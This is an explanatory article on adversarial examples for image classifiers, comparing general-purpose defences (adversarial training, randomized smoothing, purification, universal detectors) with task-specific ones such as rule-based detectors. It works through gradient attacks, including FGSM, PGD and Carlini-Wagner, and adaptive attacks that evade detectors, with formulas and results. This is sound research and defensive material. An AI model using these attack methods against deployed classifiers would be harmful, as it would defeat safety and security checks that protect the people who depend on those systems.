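# General-purpose and task-specific defences against adversarial examples

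## Adversarial examples, defences and how defences are tested

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although its true label has not changed. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the model is a neural network that classifies images. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel, passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score for each possible class (dog, truck, aeroplane). The class with the highest score is its answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could give a wrong class the highest score. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but they disagree about what kind to look for. Some want a general-purpose defence, which would work on any task unchanged or with only retraining. Others expect more from defences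 that use facts about one task and its data. The dispute is hard to follow without defining some terms, because "general", "white-box" and "99% detection" can each refer to several different claims.

The definition of an adversarial example needs someone to say what the true label is. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define it using two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. An altered input is adversarial if the alteration changes the model's answer but not the human's.

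Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every input by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the total rises by 7. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel by 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Other networks often misclassify the same altered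 image too, even if they have a different design and different training data, a property called transferability.

### The perturbation budget

Tests limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could replace a dog with a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and a norm measures the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses an L-infinity budget of 0.031 for most of the defences it attacks, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. That is about 8 of 256 grey levels, so a pixel at level 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128, and every other pixel may change by as much at the same time.

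Besides L-infinity, two other norms are common. L0 counts the pixels that differ, and L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. In a 28 × 28 grey image, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.031 gives an L2 distance of about 0.87, and turning one black pixel white gives 1. These distances are close, but under L-infinity the same two changes measure 0.031 and 1.

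No norm matches human perception exactly, and for some data the size of a change doesn't matter. An attacker can alter a malicious program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets describe real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Passing the test doesn't show that the model would withstand such an attacker.

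### Three attacks

The attacks that matter most for this dispute all use gradients. Training reduces a network's loss, a number that is high when its answer is wrong. An attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Computing this gradient directly requires access to the network's weights.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

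x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction that increases the model's loss. It takes little compute, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used it to illustrate a linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it to test a defence.

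Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times at a smaller size, clipping the image back inside the budget after each step. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run it repeatedly and keep the worst result for the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence is experimental, so the search could have missed rare points with higher loss.

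The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. The attacker picks a wrong target class and looks for the nearest image that the network puts in it. In its L2 form the search minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(best rival score − target score, −κ)

where the scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and c, which the attacker finds by repeated trial, balances closeness against success. The setting κ (kappa) is the attack confidence. At κ = 0 the search settles for an image that only just lands in the target class. At κ = 20 it gains by pushing on until the target score leads every rival by 20. Higher confidence costs a larger change and usually buys better transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect. A report that a defence stops "the Carlini-Wagner attack" therefore says little until one knows the κ.

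### Correct answers or alarms

Robust classification, one of the two families of defences, tries to give the right label despite the alteration. Its best-known method is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples made against it. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

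Detectors aim only to flag or reject suspected adversarial inputs, without finding the correct label. Carlini and Wagner (2017) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that researchers turned to detection because defences that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed. A detector may also reject a harmless image because it is blurred or noisy, and in some settings the system still has to classify that image.

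### What the attacker knows

A security claim needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. Breaking the model with a larger change is informative but does not refute the claim.

Most of the difficulty in testing defences concerns what the attacker is assumed to know. In an oblivious attack, which many papers call "zero-knowledge", the attacker does not know that a defence is present and targets the bare model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows both the model and the defence in full, including their weights. In an intermediate case, an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place but does not have it can train a copy, attack the copy and rely on the adversarial examples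 transferring to the original.

The term "white-box" can be misleading in this literature. In the glossary of *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, it means that the attacker has detailed knowledge of the victim model, and knowledge of the detector is listed separately. A paper can therefore report that its detector catches "white-box attacks" when the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know the detector existed, which makes the attack oblivious with respect to the detector.

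An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs against a particular defence after the defender has settled every detail. Only the threat model limits it. Full access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values coarsely before they reach the network. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes and projected gradient descent with default settings fails, even though misclassified images still lie within the perturbation budget. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent and uses it to continue the attack. Athalye and colleagues defeated a rounding defence this way.

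Only this last kind of attack tests a claim of security, because such a claim covers every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has written yet. Researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so there is no reason to expect the same settings to work on a new one. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker unaware of the defence a "bare-minimum" and say it does not indicate that the defence will withstand further attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 tests only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and that the two regret not making this explicit.

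A defence can survive its inventors' good-faith adaptive attacks and still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. The strength of the evidence from a defence's survival therefore depends on the effort and skill of the people who tried to break it. The situation has not changed much since. According to the review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), none yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

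The objection that few real attackers know so much has some force. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose model outsiders cannot reach calls for a different evaluation from the vision system of a self-driving car, but they reject secrecy about the method. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a key secret (Kerckhoffs' principle). The key must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness on every input meets these conditions, but a fixed secret number added to the network's output does not, because anyone can find it by subtraction.

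### Senses of "general" and "specific"

A defence can be general in at least four ways, and success in one is no guide to the others.

A defence's robustness may hold across attacks, meaning against every method of searching for adversarial examples within the same perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues aimed for this by trying to resist a whole class of changes rather than a list of known attacks. Robustness may also hold across perturbation types, for example from L-infinity changes to L2 changes or rotations. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of Mądry's group, but noted that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

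A defence may also apply to many models. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities, can be used with any ordinary feed-forward network. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the three attacks that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 succeeded against it every time, so its generality across models did not extend to attacks.

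Finally, a defence may be general in the sense that it works across datasets and kinds of data, such as photographs, X-rays, speech and programs. The debate between general-purpose and task-specific defences is about this sense, but people often argue it using evidence about a different one. For example, when Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that no single mechanism can address all adversarial threats, they mean types of attack. Their claim does not imply that a defence built for X-rays would work better on X-rays than a general one.

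A task-specific defence uses facts about one task, its data or its attackers that do not hold elsewhere, whereas attack-specific tuning fits a defence to examples from known attacks. In their 2017 tests, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Metzen and colleagues that uses the inner layers of an image classifier. It caught 99% of the examples from two weak attacks, one of them the fast gradient method. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they managed to train caught 81% while flagging 28% of normal images. Only the attack changed, not the task or the images, so the gap is not evidence for or against designing a defence for a particular task.

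Carlini and Wagner also showed that a general detection method had depended, unnoticed, on one dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which re-describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that hardly vary. The detector relied on adversarial examples putting unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that this happened on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the attacks had changed the border pixels. Those pixels are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST, since the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

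A check for blank borders could count as a task-specific defence for digit recognition, but it would be a weak one, because an attacker who knows about it can easily leave the border unchanged. A fact about a task helps a defence only if the attacker cannot easily work around it. The need to keep a malicious program working may be such a fact.

If a team retrains a general detector on chest X-rays and it catches nearly every attack, the result suggests that some domains are easier to defend. It does not show that domain knowledge improves defences, because nothing in the detector's design is specific to X-rays. To show that, a detector would have to use such knowledge, for instance where the ribs have to be, and beat the general one on the same images when the attackers know both detectors equally well.

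### Reading a detector's score

A detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold its operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also raises the false positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. The ROC curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

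A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. (Straight lines from that point to the corners of the ROC plot give an AUC of about 97%.) The detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. That region of the curve barely affects the AUC, which averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose. The rebuilt Metzen detector, with a false positive rate of 28%, would raise about 280,000 false alarms on the same inputs.

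How common attacks are depends on the setting, and a system under constant attack can tolerate more false alarms. The AUC's other weakness, at any base rate, is that the "random adversarial input" in its definition comes from whichever attack the evaluator ran. An AUC measured on oblivious attacks therefore reflects the detector's performance against oblivious attackers only. A real attacker also need not submit a random example, and can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of evading the detector, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeded.

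## The case for general-purpose defences

Supporters of general-purpose defences start from the threat model rather than the task. They specify what an attacker may change, for instance every pixel by up to 8 of 256 grey levels, and look for a training method that resists every change within that limit. If they find one, the same method should work for both road signs and skin lesions without redesign.

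General-purpose defences save engineers' time, but a better reason to use them is that they provide more evidence of whether they work. When hundreds of teams rely on one method, they can all learn of an attack that any of them discovers. Because skilled attackers are scarce, a defence that one hospital builds for one scanner may not face one until after the hospital has started using it.

### Adversarial training

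In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, the defender chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label and δ the change. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of images, the attack repeats the step

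δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ))

where α is the step size and clip keeps δ within the budget. The defender then holds δ fixed and updates the weights as usual, but on the altered images:

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to θ)

where η is the learning rate. The next batch faces a new attack on the new weights, so the network cannot get by on memorising a fixed stock of adversarial examples. The price is computation. An inner attack of ten steps means about eleven passes through the network for every one that ordinary training needs.

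The formula requires a loss with a gradient and a set of changes that don't alter the true label, so it isn't specific to photographs. Choosing those changes takes some knowledge of the task, because somebody has to judge which ones are harmless, but the training procedure stays the same.

Adversarial training owes its reputation largely to holding up better than other defences when re-tested. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training did not rely on this approach. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes of up to 0.031, while the next best defence under the same limit kept 9% when used on its own.

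### A claim that anyone can test

A stated budget also makes defences comparable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that runs the same ensemble of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry. They exclude models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop at prediction time, since these features often stop standard attacks without making the model much more robust. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks.

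AutoAttack is not itself adaptive, so a leaderboard score is weaker evidence of security. The maintainers of RobustBench reply that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. They argue that a fixed attack gives an accurate estimate once defences with the troublesome features are excluded. The leaderboard in late 2020 partly supports them. An undefended network scored 94.78% on normal images and 0.00% under attack, and three published defences scored below 1% under attack. The model from Mądry's group scored 44.04%, only about three points below the 2018 figure despite two years of better attacks.

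Scores have since risen a good deal. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. For each dataset and budget, the table shows the most robust entry beside the best accuracy on normal images of any undefended model in his comparison.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on normal images | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, normal images |
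|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These were still the best entries in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. One method, MeanSparse, tops all four lists. It suppresses small variations around the mean in a trained network's internal features. This supports the case for general-purpose defences, since no dataset needed its own defence. All of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, though, so the table doesn't show whether the method would do as well on scans or speech.

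On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an L-infinity attacker within the budget can still overturn about one in five of the leading model's correct answers, even though the ImageNet budget is only half the CIFAR-10 one. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the operator bears that loss however rare attacks are. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an undefended one of the same architecture, the robust model's accuracy without an attack was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 (for the L-infinity budget), 8.5 lower on ImageNet and 14 lower on CIFAR-100.

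More training data and larger networks can improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as the network and its synthetic training set grew, but levelled off near 90%. Part of the shortfall came from altered images that also fool people, and so are not adversarial examples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training that also used the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, improved both robust and normal accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used up to 50 million generated images. Supporters of general defences hope for this kind of progress, since better generators and more computation should help in many fields. It may be slower where there are too few real examples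 to train a good generator.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training leaves open the possibility that a better attack exists. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, closes that question for small enough changes. The defender takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and answers with the class that wins the most votes. If the top class wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

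R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of an image "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. If it labels 99% of them "dog", R rises to about 1.16. R is zero when p is 50%.

The formula comes from a worst case. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The number of votes for "dog" falls fastest if the region that the classifier calls "dog" has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If a share p of a Gaussian cloud lies on the "dog" side of that boundary, the cloud's centre is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from it. The attacker has to move the centre that far before half of the copies land on the other side, and at least as far for a region of any other shape with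 the same p.

In practice, the defender estimates a lower bound on p from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses. If 100,000 noisy copies all agree and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the bound on p is about 0.99993 and the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. Raising σ extends the radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. The guarantee also covers only stability, so if the smoothed classifier labels a dog as a cat, that wrong label may hold throughout a large radius.

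Smoothing is attractive as a general-purpose defence because it treats the classifier as a black box and no adaptive attack can break its guarantee. But the guarantee is narrower than it looks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an L2 radius of 0.64 covers a shift of only about 3 grey levels in all of them at once, whereas the usual L-infinity budget allows 8. Smoothing also requires data to which Gaussian noise can sensibly be added, such as pixels or sound waves. There is no obvious way to add 0.5 to a word or a program instruction.

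### Cleaning the input

Purification puts a generative model in front of the classifier. The model learns what normal inputs look like and replaces each incoming input with a similar one to which it assigns a high probability. A diffusion model can do this by adding enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removing the noise step by step before passing the result to the classifier. The perturbation survives if the model adds too little noise, while too much may change the content of the image, such as turning a dog into a different animal. One purifier can protect any classifier that works on the same kind of image, without retraining the classifier.

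Early purifiers did badly under white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Song and colleagues' purifier to 9% on CIFAR-10, and that of Samangouei and colleagues' purifier to 55% on MNIST. They argued that the principle behind the second purifier offered no protection, and that it kept 55% accuracy only because imperfections interfered with the theoretically optimal attack.

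A purifier leaves some images unchanged because they already look normal. One attack technique is to search only among those images for one that is close to the original and that the classifier gets wrong. If such an image exists, purification does not stop the attack. Better generators may leave fewer of these images, but they do not remove the problem in principle. Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack in practice because the attacker has to average gradients over many random runs. Their randomness also keeps them off RobustBench, which makes their results harder to compare with those of adversarial training.

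### Two detectors that claim to be universal

A universal detector is an attractive goal because detectors can leave the classifier's normal accuracy unchanged except for false alarms. An older detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality could be trained on one attack and detect others, but its inventors tested it only on images. Two papers from 2025 make much broader claims.

Nearly all attacks must turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output, so the change has to grow as it passes through the network. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) use this growth to detect attacks in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*. They train a small network on normal inputs to predict the activations of the last hidden layer from parts of a few earlier layers. The prediction is close for normal inputs but worse for adversarial ones, because their late activations have moved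 further than expected from the early ones. The prediction error serves as the detection score.

The detector's average AUC was 0.99 on ImageNet and 0.97 on CIFAR-100 against seven attacks on six image classifiers. In these image tests, the attackers had full knowledge of the classifier and none of the detector. On video, the average was 0.93 against two attacks on two action-recognition models. On speech, it was 0.99, but the only attack was the weak fast gradient sign method. The detector takes about 0.0004 seconds per image. A diffusion-based detector with similar scores took 3 seconds, about 7,500 times as long.

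Mumcu and Yilmaz ran an adaptive attack on one image model. The attack raises the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's prediction error low, and it cut the detector's AUC to between 0.78 and 0.81. At 0.78, the detector rates an adversarial image as more normal than a real one 22% of the time. A stronger attack might lower the AUC further. The AUC hardly changed as they raised the attack's budget from 4 to 128 grey levels, although 128 is enough to turn any photograph a uniform grey. Athalye and colleagues list an attack's failure to improve with a larger budget as a sign that it is not working properly. The detector also shuffled the order of its inputs at random, and the attack's stated objective does not average over that randomness. Mumcu and Yilmaz themselves call for more research on attackers who know the detector.

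A "universal" detector can still need some tuning. On CIFAR-100, one model's detector reached an AUC of 0.97 against one attack when it used attention layers 5 to 7, but only 0.75 with layers 8, 13 and 17, which the same model's detector used for ImageNet. The choice of layers for CIFAR-100 came from a trial with two of the attacks that also appear in the main results, so the method was mildly tuned to specific attacks, even though its appeal is that it needs no such tuning.

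*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents the second detector, TRAIT, which uses copies of the network saved after every round of training. It runs each input through all the copies and measures how much each copy's output differs from the final model's, which gives a curve over training time. A small network compresses the curve, a Fourier transform splits it into frequencies, and a one-class classifier trained only on normal inputs flags whatever falls outside the usual range. Without the transform, detection of one attack fell from 97.94% to 43.20%.

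Gao and colleagues tested TRAIT on an unusually wide range of data and tasks: four image datasets, spoken digits, full speech recognition, film reviews, temperature forecasts and age estimation from photographs. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected about 95% to nearly 100% of adversarial inputs. In most of these tests, however, the attacker knew at most the final model and had no access to the saved copies.

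Their adaptive attack does give the attacker every saved copy, and it penalises any difference between the adversarial input's curve and the original image's. When they required a close match, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT caught 95.20% of those, at a false positive rate of 2.44%. These results are not decisive, because the attack was again the fast gradient sign method, on one CIFAR-10 model, and a single step is a poor way to both fool the classifier and match a curve. The attack also tried to match the original image's curve, although any curve within the normal range would evade TRAIT. An iterative attack aimed at the final detection score would be a much better test.

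The two papers support generality across kinds of data only when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who does, one paper reports a substantial drop in performance on an image model, and the other includes only a weak test on a different image model. Neither paper tested an adaptive attack on speech, text or video.

### Robustness to one kind of change at a time

A defence can also fail because the attacker makes a different kind of change from the one it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8 grey levels, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 1.74. The L2 budget is only 0.5, but an attacker can use it all on one number and shift that by 127 grey levels, sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A network trained only against the L-infinity attacker has not been trained on changes like this. Small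 rotations and translations lie outside both budgets, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to them.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, more robustness to one type of change necessarily means less robustness to another. In their experiments, networks trained against several types at once were less robust to each type than networks trained against that type alone. On MNIST, training against L-infinity, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L2 together gave only about 50% robust accuracy. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which the attack used in training stops getting useful gradients from the network. Because MNIST is the easiest of the standard datasets, this result is a serious setback for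 the hope that one round of training can protect against every type of change.

The defender can widen the inner maximisation to cover several norms by running an attack under each norm on every image, then training on the worst result or the average. Maini, Wong and Kolter later combined the attacks into one, which computes a move for each norm at every step and keeps whichever raises the loss most. The min-max formula stays the same, but the larger set of permitted changes requires more computation, and the defender still has to list the kinds of change in advance.

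Testing on changes that nobody trained against addresses that last weakness. Kang and colleagues built attacks for this purpose in 2019, including adversarial versions of fog, snow and image compression. The maintainers of RobustBench cite that work when they list robustness to unseen perturbations among the reasons to keep studying norm budgets. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing framework that attacks ten models from the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard under L1 and L2 budgets as well. Its developers claim that this exposes worst-case failures that single-norm tests hide. Such tests may lower the scores of general defences, but they make claims about those defences more honest, because each score comes with a list of the changes it covers.

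Supporters of general defences can also point out that task-specific defences face the same objection. A defence built for chest X-rays has to cope with rotated, blurred and speckled X-rays, because restricting the task to X-rays does not by itself restrict how they can be altered.

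## The case for defences built for one task

Supporters of task-specific defences say that a defender may gain four advantages by working on one task. These advantages are independent, and many tasks offer only one or two of them.

### What one task offers a defender

Normal inputs vary less within one task than across many, so a defender can define "normal" more narrowly. Suppose a detector measures a feature that follows a bell curve over normal inputs, and flags any input above the 99th percentile of normal values. If an attack raises the feature by two standard deviations, the detector catches about 37% of adversarial inputs. In a narrower task where the feature varies half as much, the same attack raises it by four standard deviations, and the detector catches about 95%. This assumes that the attacker doesn't know which feature the detector measures. The calculation also holds for a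 general detector retrained on the narrow data, so it doesn't support building domain knowledge into the defence.

Some tasks have structure that an attack disturbs. A system may give several answers that have to fit together, or take inputs whose parts depend on each other, such as successive moments of speech. An attacker who changes one answer may leave the others unchanged, and the defender can look for the mismatch without having seen examples of attacks.

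Some domains limit what an attacker can change. Malware has to keep working, for instance, so a defender can look for features that its author cannot easily alter. Such a limit would still help against an attacker who knew everything about the defence.

Finally, deployed systems differ in the attackers they face and the mistakes they can tolerate. For a spam filter, losing an important email is worse than letting one piece of spam through. A social network can ban an account after its first forbidden upload, which leaves the attacker few attempts. Designers cannot account for such facts if they have no deployment in mind.

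### Realistic attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known statement of this last argument. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a small norm budget. The stated motive in most of these papers was security. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original. They concluded that the papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games".

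Gilmer and colleagues give examples with looser limits on the attacker. They count any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, which is broader than the usual definition. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film it from a television screen. A spammer has no original image to stay close to and can compose one from scratch. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning.

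They also attacked the MNIST model from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they altered the background without limit but left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts. The model's designers had never claimed it would resist such changes. But a person can still read the digits, so an attacker who only has to preserve content would have no reason to stay within the budget.

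Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He held that errors matter more to security when attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The figure is similar for RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 defence under L-infinity changes. If all errors are equally harmful, and the best undefended model scores about 0% under attack, the defended model does better only when more than about 7.3% of inputs are adversarial.

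Gilmer and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming to improve security should describe a plausible attacker, ideally one already attacking a real system. They advise defenders facing attackers who can submit almost anything to counter concrete threats within one domain before trying to generalise. They also want designers to consider measures outside the classifier, such as having a voice assistant notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

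Their argument is mainly about choosing the threat model. They do not claim that task-specific defences are more robust, and they ran no experiment comparing the two kinds. They accept research on small perturbations, provided that it is presented as machine learning rather than security. One of their proposals, testing models on types of alteration held out from training, suits general-purpose defences just as well. Most of this argument is compatible with Carlini and colleagues' reply that a norm budget is a minimum test.

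### Turning label rules into a detector

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, built a detector that uses facts about a task directly. One of them, Angelo Sotgiu, gives a fuller account in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023). Their classifier can give one image several labels, each with its own score between 0 and 1. In their small illustration there are four labels and four rules:

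- a cat is an animal;
- a motorbike is a vehicle;
- a vehicle is not an animal;
- every image shows at least one of the four.

The method turns each rule into a penalty that is near 0 when the scores obey the rule and near 1 when they clearly break it. For "if A and B, then C", the penalty is

score(A) × score(B) × (1 − score(C))

The penalty for "a cat is an animal" is therefore score(cat) × (1 − score(animal)). For "at least one of the four", it is the product of (1 − score) over all four labels. The image's total penalty, φ (phi), is a weighted sum of these penalties.

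Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a motorbike until the scores are 0.95 for cat, 0.10 for animal, 0.05 for motorbike and 0.90 for vehicle. The first rule contributes 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, and with equal weights φ comes to about 0.95. An ordinary cat picture with scores of 0.95, 0.98, 0.01 and 0.02 has a φ of about 0.05. The detector rejects any image whose φ exceeds a threshold. The experimenters set this threshold so that the detector would reject about 10% of normal validation images.

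The same penalties can help train the classifier. Training then minimises

ordinary loss on labelled images + λ × average φ over the training images

where λ sets the importance of the rules. Because φ needs no labels, unlabelled images can contribute too. Training encourages the network to obey the rules on images like those in the training set, but nothing makes it do so elsewhere. The detector relies on this gap, since an attack may push an image into a region where the scores no longer fit together.

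There is no gap if the cat and animal scores rise and fall together even on unusual images. An attack that produces a false "cat" then also produces a false "animal", and φ stays low. Melacci's group call this pairing. Another weakness is that an "if" rule holds trivially when its condition is false, so an attacker could satisfy many rules by driving every score to zero. The rule requiring at least one label prevents this. In the experiments, either that rule or a rule making the main labels mutually exclusive had ten times the weight of the others.

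### The results, with and without knowledge of the rules

The experiments used three image collections. ANIMALS has 8,287 pictures and 33 labels. Seven of the labels are species, such as zebra and albatross, and the rest are broader properties. Its rules include "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". The CIFAR-100 rules link 100 classes to 20 broader ones, and the PASCAL-Part rules link objects to their parts, such as motorbikes to wheels, headlights, handlebars and saddles.

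To test an attacker who knows the rules, the researchers searched for an altered image x′ within an L2 budget that minimises

max(p, −κ) − min(n, κ) + ρ · φ(x′)

Here p is the raw score of the lowest-scoring correct label, and n is the raw score of the highest-scoring wrong label. The attack lowers p and raises n, and κ limits how far it pushes each. The attack takes the rules into account only when ρ is above zero, in which case it also searches for an image whose labels are wrong but consistent with the rules.

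The table gives Sotgiu's results on the seven species in ANIMALS, for a budget of 0.5. The transferred attack was built using a copy of the network trained on different data, and did not take the rules into account. APGD-CE is an improved form of projected gradient descent. Here it used the network's weights but not the rules. Neural Rejection is a general-purpose detector that rejects images whose internal features lie far from those of the training data.

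| Defence | No attack | Transferred attack | APGD-CE, weights known | Weights and rules known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 51.2% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Rules in training only | 99.1% | 76.7% | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Rule check only | 92.7% | 88.9% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Rules in training and rule check | 93.2% | 98.3% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6% | 91.0% | 38.3% | 37.3% |

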